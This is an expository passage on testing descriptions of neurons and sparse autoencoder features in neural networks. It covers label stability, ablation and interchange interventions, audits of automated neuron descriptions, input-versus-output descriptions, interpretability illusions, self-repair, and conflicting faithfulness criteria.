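A tester can also check whether a neuron's label stays the same when the data changes slightly. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. From a probing dataset of, say, 10,000 images, they draw 10,000 with replacement, so some images repeat and others are left out. They run the labeling method on this new dataset and record the winning concept. After 100 rounds, they add concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent winner, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the rounds. A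 neuron's set might contain only "signage", or it might contain five competing labels.

They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, assuming that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other candidate's by some fixed margin. Under these assumptions, the chance that a single round picks the wrong concept shrinks as the margin or the dataset grows. Both assumptions are questionable for a polysemantic neuron, since two concepts may fit about equally well or no candidate may fit at all.

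They tried this on three image networks with two labeling methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons with words using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The table shows how often the most frequent concept won and how many concepts it took to cover 90% of the rounds, both averaged over neurons.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top concept wins | CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed | Network Dissection: top concept wins | Network Dissection: concepts needed |
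|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

The extra computation is modest because the networks process the images only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 rounds added about 30% to the running time.

A stable label can still be wrong, because all the rounds reuse the same images and so share any blind spot in the original dataset. An unstable label is more informative, since it gives the user a reason not to rely on it. CLIP-Dissect labeled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on how many images it was given, from 100 to 50,000. With Network Dissection on ConvNeXt-Base, the most frequent label came up in only 28% of the rounds on average, so a user who ran the method once would usually get a label that most other runs would not repeat.

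## Does changing the unit have the effect the description predicts?

An intervention test checks a unit's description by setting the unit's activation to a new value, running the rest of the model as usual, and comparing the output with what the description predicts. Anyone who plans to edit a model needs this test more than the observational one, because an edit is itself an intervention.

### Three ways to change a unit

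Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, especially if the unit's activation is rarely zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention this problem in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and use the average in their main experiments. If a neuron handles years, ablating it should make the model worse at questions about years. This prediction is vague because damaging almost any part of a model makes it worse at something, so a careful tester also ablates random units for comparison.

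Amplification raises the activation by adding a constant to it or holding it at a high value. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), adding a constant to a single neuron associated with "work" made a specially trained model write much more about work when continuing "Once upon a time,". The right strength is hard to find because too small an increase has no visible effect and too large an increase makes the model repeat itself. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore ran each prompt at four increasing strengths in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

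An interchange intervention sets a unit's activation on a base prompt b to the value it has on a similar source prompt s. For example, b could be "The year after 2023 is" and s could be "The year after 2000 is". The model should complete prompts of the form "The year after Y is" with Y + 1.

1. Run the model on the source and record the neuron's activation, a(s), at the token "2000".
2. Run the model on the base, but overwrite the neuron's activation at "2023" with a(s). Everything after that point computes with the new value.
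3. Compare the next token with the answer to the source, 2001.

Huang and colleagues call the share of pairs that pass the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For N pairs of prompts:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ [ τ(M with a ← a(s), run on b) = τ(M run on s) ]

M is the model, τ picks out the part of the output that matters (here the next token), and the square bracket counts as 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they aren't. Suppose that a test has four pairs and gives these results:

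| Year in base | Year in source | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2000 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 1987 | 1990 | 1991 | 1988 |
| 2000 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |
| 1990 | 1945 | 1946 | 1991 |

The IIA is 2/4, or 50%. In both failures, the model gave its ordinary answer to the base prompt. The test is strict because it requires one particular wrong answer, so changing a neuron doesn't count as a success if it causes some other error. The model also has to solve the task without the intervention, since otherwise a failure could mean that it can't do the task.

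Swapping the value of one neuron may not have the predicted effect, because many others still hold the value for 2023. Testers can therefore swap the values of a group of neurons at once, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit.

### The audit of GPT-4's descriptions

Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. For the observational test, they drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection.

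They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description. They checked both sets by hand and removed the few bad or ambiguous sentences.

The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), and the descriptions covered half of the strings on which the neurons fired (a recall of 0.50). The average F1 was 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored zero, so the descriptions did contain information. But these were supposed to be the best ones. Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so a score of 0.95 was no more reassuring than one of 0.8. (The audit was strict in one respect: it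 counted any activation above zero as firing, however faint.)

Some of the errors would matter a great deal to someone editing the model. The neuron described as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", and it tended not to fire on days without "on" before them. Another neuron was described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it fired about as strongly when the sentence said "major" or "significant". Deleting this neuron to change how the model writes about small changes would also affect how it writes about large ones. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that missed some of their neurons' firings and found at least six in which the neuron fired on the opposite of the described concept. Most of the missed firings had no clear relation to the description, although they often formed a coherent concept of their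 own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

A simple classifier trained on the activations of 16 neurons with similar descriptions predicted the concept with an F1 of 0.73, only slightly better than the 0.69 it reached with 16 random neurons from the same layer.

For the intervention half, they chose six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 of the descriptions, or 27%, mention one of them. They wrote two tasks for each concept that GPT-2 XL could already solve. For locations, one task was to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". After a swap with a prompt about another country, the model should name that country's capital instead. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts. ("The year after Y is" was their illustration, and the number tasks they ran were converting units and comparing dates.)

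They then ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top K percent of each ranking, for values of K from 1 to 100:

- by the score of a GPT-4 description that mentions the concept
- by activation correlation, meaning how strongly the neuron fires on the concept's tokens and how weakly on the other tokens in the test prompts
- at random

On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about the same effect as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons were the exception, but even they did far worse than neurons chosen by correlation, which came out well ahead across the tasks. In the first layer, the top 20% by correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted. (Arora and colleagues have since found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 that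 change the model's answers to questions about state capitals.)

The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves. But the descriptions also mostly only tied with random selection, which had no such advantage. Huang and colleagues conclude that picking neurons at random would work about as well as using these descriptions to decide which weights to edit.

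This was a turning point because the descriptions failed at the task people most wanted them for. Choosing features by correlation may not be good enough either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to change a model's behavior.

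### How a half-wrong description earns a perfect score

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a description can score well and still be unfaithful. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The neuron doesn't fire on half of what the description covers, so the description's precision is 0.50.

In OpenAI's mix of top and random excerpts, the five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the description is right about them. The mistake becomes visible only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. The audit would catch the error easily, because half of the strings that fit the description are "2001".

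The example works only because "year 2000 and 2001" is precise. Many real descriptions are too vague to disprove. One of GPT-4's was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether that neuron should fire on a question mark, because "specifically" could limit the claim to periods or just introduce them as the main example. Another description, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", could refer to every word that starts with those letters or to all the English prefixes that negate a word, including "un" and "non".

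When a colleague says something like this and the stakes are high, we ask them what they mean. Huang and colleagues point out that we can't do this with current automatic descriptions. They suggest writing descriptions in a restricted form of English or in a programming language, but admit that readers would need training to understand them. A short program for "four-digit years" would settle which strings count, but it is harder to imagine one for sarcasm. Even a precise description of the inputs wouldn't tell us what the neuron does to the output.

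### Firing and effect depend on different weights

GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from excerpts and activations. These reflect a neuron's input vector k and offset b but not its output vector v, through which an edit changes the model's behavior.

Multiplying v by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives a quick estimate of what v does. Suppose v = (0, 0.5, −1) and the matrix holds the vector (0, 2, 0) for the token "war", (0, 0, 1) for "peace" and (1, 0, 0) for "tax". The dot products with v are 1, −1 and 0, so each unit of activation raises the score of "war" by 1, lowers the score of "peace" by 1 and does not change the score of "tax". This is only a first guess because the calculation skips normalization and every layer after the neuron.

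Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote descriptions from the tokens that rank highest in this calculation. They also tried a more direct method, which amplifies the unit on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. One of their units fires on text about business and finance, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. These findings are consistent because the unit promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who knew only what activates the unit might delete it to make the model say less about business, and get a different change from the one they expected.

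One study tested descriptions against effects by amplifying a unit while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then doing the same with two random units. A judge model read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions written from activating inputs better predicted when a unit fires, while those written from outputs were usually better at predicting its effect. Combining the two kinds gave the best results on both tests. Predicting effects was hard for every method, with success rates reaching about 66% for units in the residual stream and only 45% to 50% for units in MLP layers.

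### How often the two sides differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, like business and war. The descriptions of the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

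In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question with an AI agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation). For each feature, the agent describes what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. The agent tests all three descriptions and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

The input description passes if the feature activates on at least 80% of the prompts that should activate it and stays inactive on at least 80% of closely related prompts that shouldn't. For example, a feature described as "cats" should stay inactive on most prompts about similar animals. For the output description, the agent changes the feature's activation and records which tokens become more or less likely. The description gains credit for covering tokens the feature promotes and loses credit for covering tokens it suppresses. A judge model rates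 the connection between the input and output descriptions.

DAFI was run on 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, and both the input and output descriptions passed for 215 of them. For 70.7% of these 215, the two descriptions did not express the same core concept. The researchers used a language model to help sort the features into three categories, Equivalent, Shift and Break, and checked the results themselves.

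| The feature fires on | It promotes | Category | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Equivalent | 29.3% |
| tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Shift | 63.7% |
| "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" | Break | 7.0% |

The 70.7% includes many mild cases. An editor who read the description "tourism" would not be very surprised that the feature promotes Malibu. But another feature in the Shift category fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which few people would guess from what activates it. It is hard to see how anyone could guess that a feature for "progress" promotes British English. The share depends on how one distinguishes a related concept from the same concept, which is probably why it differs from the 59% in the smaller comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For most features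 in both samples, though, an accurate description of what activates the feature did not fully predict what it promotes.

### Units that detect something without controlling it

A unit can also detect a concept very well yet have little useful effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the list of tokens that the feature's output vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list, and the output score measures how much more likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature. Few features scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, while those in the last third of the model mostly had high output scores.

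An early feature fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no recognizable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A later feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Searching for features by the inputs that activate them would favor the "primary" feature, even though the "hair" feature is much better for steering.

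Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores before steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, this raised the score for one layer of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546, still well below the 1.075 achieved by asking for the concept in the prompt. Liu and colleagues later improved steering further on a smaller Gemma model by using DAFI's descriptions of both sides to choose features.

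The gap between detection and control also appears with medical questions. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activations indicate that a model is about to give a false answer. A simple classifier detected these errors in four open models with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. But steering the neurons most associated with errors, across 16 combinations of model and dataset, did not reduce errors meaningfully more than steering random neurons. A likely reason is that many other neurons carry the same information, so it remains when a few selected neurons are changed. In one model, a classifier using 500 random neurons from the best layer detected errors almost as well as the best classifier (AUROC 0.807 against 0.808).

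Sometimes units other than the ones described control the behavior. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision model that fills in the hidden parts of radar images. Speckle, a grainy noise in these images, makes the model's reconstructions worse. They found 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle. To try to repair the damage, they gave those neurons the activations they have on a noise-free version of the same scene, which is an interchange intervention. The reconstruction became slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% of the lost accuracy.

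They also chose 64 other neurons in the first MLP layer by estimating how much each one's change in activation affects the reconstruction. Restoring these neurons recovered 44.1% of the loss on new scenes, and 96.5% of that gain remained when the 36 speckle neurons were held at their noisy values. As a further control, they gave the 64 neurons clean activations from a different scene, adjusted so that the change was equally large. This made the reconstruction worse, so the original gain came from information about the right scene and not from the size of the change. The experiment covers only one vision model and mostly synthetic images, but its design is unusually good because it tests both the neurons that a description would pick and the ones that turn out to matter.

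### One feature, many effects

Even a correct output description might hold only in some contexts. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the residual stream, scaled by the feature's activation. Later layers process the changed stream together with the rest of the prompt, so the effect on the final token scores can vary.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They ablate one feature in many different contexts and record the change in the scores of all tokens each time. If Δᵢ is the list of changes in context i, the simplest statistic is the average agreement between contexts:

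C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of different contexts i and k

The cosine is 1 if two lists of changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A feature might help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Ablating it then lowers the score of "apple" when that word is "apple", and the score of "car" when it is "car". If the vocabulary held only those two tokens and each score fell by 1, the changes would be (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and their cosine would be 0. No single direction in the output describes the feature's effect, even though it helps copy the earlier word in both cases.

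Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like, and contrast them with value-like features, which are tied to stable information such as the country a city is in. They looked for both kinds in Gemma-2-2B with three types of sparse autoencoder. To find pointer-like features, they kept those active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying, applying made-up rules and translating words. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words and the model has to give the right label. Ablating nine pointer-like features together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average.

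Only three of 239 pointer-like cases had effects with a single consistent direction. The effects of value-like features were more orderly, and between 14% and 36% of those with enough data, depending on the type of autoencoder, showed some low-dimensional structure. But a single consistent direction was even rarer among them, at 25 out of 10,632. So a feature can have a clear description and a causal role without giving an editor a control that works the same way everywhere.

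This standard is demanding because the comparison covers the whole vocabulary. A feature could reliably make "France" less likely and still get a low C because thousands of other tokens shift unpredictably. Such a feature might be good enough for someone who only wants to change one answer, though the other shifts are side effects that anyone editing a model should worry about. The results also come from one layer of one small model.

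### What the weights show without any text

Descriptions based on activations depend on which text the tester happened to use. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid this by working from the weights. A feature has one vector that reads from the residual stream, r, and another that writes to it, w. They compare these with the parts of the model that come before and after:

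- r · (embedding of a token) estimates how strongly that input token switches the feature on.
- w · (output vector of a token) estimates how much the feature raises that token's score.
- w × (query matrix of an attention head in the next layer) shows how the feature changes what the current token looks for in other tokens.
- w × (key matrix of the same head) shows how the feature changes the chance that later tokens attend to this one.

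They normalize w before the last three calculations. The first two produce readable lists of tokens. The attention calculations show roles that no list of tokens would reveal. For example, a feature might control which positions the model attends to without being tied to any recognizable word.

In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers had a coherent list of input tokens, such as variants of one word, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share of features with a coherent list of output tokens rose from almost zero at the start to more than half in the last layer. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix to read in tokens and to score them at the end, coherent lists of both kinds were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples, so the pattern across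 layers is more informative than any single figure.

Researchers checked the predictions by ablation. For each feature with a coherent output list, they picked a comparison feature that fired at the same position and had a similar-sized write vector but no coherent list. They removed each in turn and measured the change in the score of the top token on the first feature's list. Removing the feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The features they had flagged for their role in attention also changed attention much more than comparison features did.

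The checks used the prompt on which each feature fires most strongly, which is the most favorable case. They show that the weights are a good guide to a feature's direct effect on that prompt. Hoang and colleagues studied how far the effect carries over to other prompts, and their results are discouraging.

### A description fit for editing

To guide edits safely, a description would first need to identify what causes the unit to fire, and finding that cause can itself require an intervention. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe an image feature for "despair" that fires most strongly on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back to the input and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Among the first 100 features in one late layer, about 14% fired in places that didn't match their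 cause. Attention in language models also mixes information from different positions, so the token on which a unit fires may not be what causes it to fire.

The description should state the size and sign of the unit's effect on the output. It should also say whether the tester amplified the unit, removed it or swapped its activation, because success with one doesn't guarantee success with the others. If the unit works only as part of a group, the description should be of the group. Since effects vary with context, it should list the kinds of prompt tested, how much the effects varied, and what happened on text unrelated to the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an intervention can succeed through a route that the unmodified model doesn't use, so a passed test still leaves some doubt.

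For the tourism feature, such a description might start with "Fires on words about tourism. Increasing its activation on such text makes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai, more likely." DAFI's published description gives about this much information. Anyone deleting the feature would also need to know how much less likely those names become without it, whether that holds for questions about Hawaii's geography as well as travel brochures, and whether the model's answers on other topics get worse.

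## When does a passed test prove less than it seems to?

A unit that the model doesn't use can pass an intervention test, and a unit that it relies on can fail one. This happens because the tester observes the model after changing it, and the changed model may not work the way the original did.

### A pathway that opens only during the test

Swapping a unit's activation between two prompts changes the output only if the activation differs between the prompts and the output depends on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated neurons, neither of which carries the information in normal use.

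Their example is a network with three hidden neurons and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden activations (x, 0, x). It then multiplies these by (0, 2, 1) and adds up the results, so the output is always x. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output because its output weight is zero. The second neuron is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but its activation is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from the third neuron.

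Suppose somebody tests the direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the first two neurons. A swap along a direction replaces only the part of the hidden activations h that lies along it:

new h = h(base) + (d · h(source) − d · h(base)) d

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the swap works as follows.

1. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
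2. Their values along d are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times d, which is (2, 2, 0), to the base activations gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The direction passes the test perfectly, since the network answers as if its input were 5. But the third neuron, the only one that carries the input to the output, is still 1. The difference in the disconnected neuron's values between the two inputs has pushed the dormant neuron to 2, which no input produces. If the tester instead replaces the full values of the first two neurons with those from input 5, the activations become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

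### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

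They searched this MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the answer as intended. They mainly measured how much the swap reduced the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. A 100% reduction means the two names score equally on average.

They also repeated each swap without the disconnected part of the direction. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its hidden activations have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, they treated anything the three main name-copying heads don't read as disconnected.

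| What they swapped | Cut in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction has a clear effect, but most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist in a layer that has learned nothing about names.

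Both checks take little compute, and anyone who finds a direction by training can run them. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers have computed at that token has to pass through it. If the tester searches in an MLP instead, a signal can bypass it.

They found similar directions in GPT-2 XL that change the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, and showed that small weight edits can work through the same kind of pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

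### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as discoveries about representations spread over many neurons, and they point out that removing the disconnected part can also make a good unit look bad. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is the direction (0, 0, 1). Without its disconnected part it becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

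The third neuron gives 1.8 only if the tester leaves its remainder at the reduced length. If the tester rescales the remainder to length 1, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction d then gives 5 too, because this network's output depends on only one combination of hidden neurons, so both remainders point the same way. Without rescaling, d gives 2.6, which looks better than the third neuron's 1.8. So the check can't pick out the misleading direction in this network, which was supposed to illustrate it. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one, so remainders can point in different directions and the check can be more informative.

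Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They see a swap that flips 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6% of the prompts right, as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall a lot while the model's behavior stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three parts with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

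The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy network looks different if its axes are rotated, and that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two real signals that cancel out. They think such cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to happen in every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model. Someone planning an edit doesn't need to settle this question. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the name signal in the residual stream, where 70% of swaps succeeded, and hardly any of it in the MLP, where 4% did.

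### Training for a bigger effect

In the table above, the learned direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that this is common. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS's median score is two to three times that of swapping the whole state.

They proved that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, as long as the changes are small enough to treat the network as linear. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. The three-neuron network is exactly linear, so its numbers add up exactly. With the same base and source as before:

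- a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4
- a swap along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4
- a swap of the third neuron raises it by 4

The sum is 4, the same as for swapping everything. A researcher who reported only the first of these effects would credit a pair of neurons whose combined effect is zero.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to find parts of the state whose effect the rest of the state counteracts. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to make a small Qwen model judge a movie "terrible" instead of "great". Swapping along this direction in the model's final state moved the log odds between the two words three times as far as replacing the entire review. They then changed only the training objective, to a squared error that is smallest when the swap has the same effect as replacing the input. Across fourteen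 models, this brought the learned direction's effect close to that of replacing the input, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

The problem can also cause a test to identify false locations. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than a whole-state swap at most sites inside the network, including some where the whole-state swap had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend comparing every learned effect with that of a whole-state swap, which involves no training.

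Choosing neurons by their descriptions avoids this bias. But picking the neuron with the largest effect out of thousands could favor neurons whose effects other neurons normally cancel, so comparing with the whole layer is useful there too.

### States the model never enters

Every input to the three-neuron network gives activations of the form (x, 0, x), so the state after the swap, (3, 2, 1), can't occur in normal use. A swap can therefore put the model in an unnatural state, as zeroing and amplification can, even though the model produced each of the swapped values.

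Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced one way in which this distorts results. Before it computes the final token scores, a language model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a component usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a component in the last layer, the change in a token's score is

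(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the component's own contribution

Suppose the right token has a score of 12, an attention head contributes 0.2 of it, and zeroing the head gives S/S′ = 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.2, or about +0.04. Removing the head raises the right token's score even though the head's contribution was positive. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases in Pythia-160M, a small open model, when they zeroed a head in the last attention layer.

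They compared three kinds of ablation on another head in this model, using the tokens where that head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value during the test.

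Amplification has a different problem, because the next layer may partly counteract it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open models, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. This happens on nearly all tokens of ordinary text. When they scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer's counteracting effect grew roughly in proportion, but it began to weaken once the contribution exceeded about twice its normal size.

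Steering can require up to ten times a feature's highest observed activation, possibly because the next layer corrects smaller changes. The researchers who suggested this explanation haven't tested it. If it is correct, a unit might seem to have no effect at moderate strengths, then have a large effect once the change is too big to correct. That large effect would show what the unit can do under extreme conditions, not what it does in normal use. Testers can reduce the risk of confusing the two by recording how active the unit gets on ordinary text and reporting which results fall within that range.

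### Units that matter but look idle

Sometimes ablating an important unit barely changes the output, because later layers compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this compensation by comparing an ablation's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output if all other parts of the model keep their original activations. The total effect also includes how later layers respond. If the direct effect lowers the right token's score by 0.5, but the total effect lowers it by only 0.2, later layers have made up for 0.3.

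In one experiment, researchers gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated.

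Part of the compensation came from other attention layers that took over the removed layer's function. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading token. For example, an attention layer might add 1 to a token's score, and an MLP layer might respond by subtracting 0.7. If the attention layer is removed, the MLP layer no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, so dropout does not explain why it learned to compensate.

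When Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models in several families, running on ordinary text, later parts of the model made up for some of the loss on average, an effect called self-repair. The amount varied widely, even for the same head. Later layers might compensate for almost nothing on one token and for more than the whole loss on the next. By a rough estimate, the change in the final normalization layer's divisor alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

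A few MLP neurons also accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single one of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons often made up for a tenth of a removed head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

McGrath and colleagues warn that MLP neurons of this kind may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's own computations. A description written from text excerpts would probably miss what they do.

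These studies show that a small total effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing. Also measuring the direct effect, or ablating the suspected backups together with the component, can reveal whether other components compensate for its loss. The studies removed attention heads or entire layers, so they don't show how much of a single MLP neuron's effect the rest of the model would restore.

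For someone editing a model, the total effect is usually what matters, because the later layers will compensate in the edited model too. A bigger worry is that this compensation varies between prompts. Deleting a unit may look harmless on average and still do damage on the prompts where nothing compensates, so the worst results matter as well as the average.

### Criteria that disagree

Even a test that works as intended may measure something other than what the tester had in mind. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied this problem for explanations of which parts of an input mattered, not for descriptions of neurons. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form with three components: which changed inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to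 combine the results.

Three popular criteria can provably rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In one example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Each explanation assigns importance values to the four features and selects the two with the highest values.

- Infidelity is the average squared error when the values predict the effect of removing each feature. Lower is better.
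- Sufficiency is how far the score falls if the model gets only the two selected features. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls without those two features. Higher is better.

| Importance values | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

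A different explanation ranks highest by each criterion (in bold), although none of the explanations contains a mistake. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features are almost useless without the others. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criterion has to fit what the explanation claims and what people use it for.

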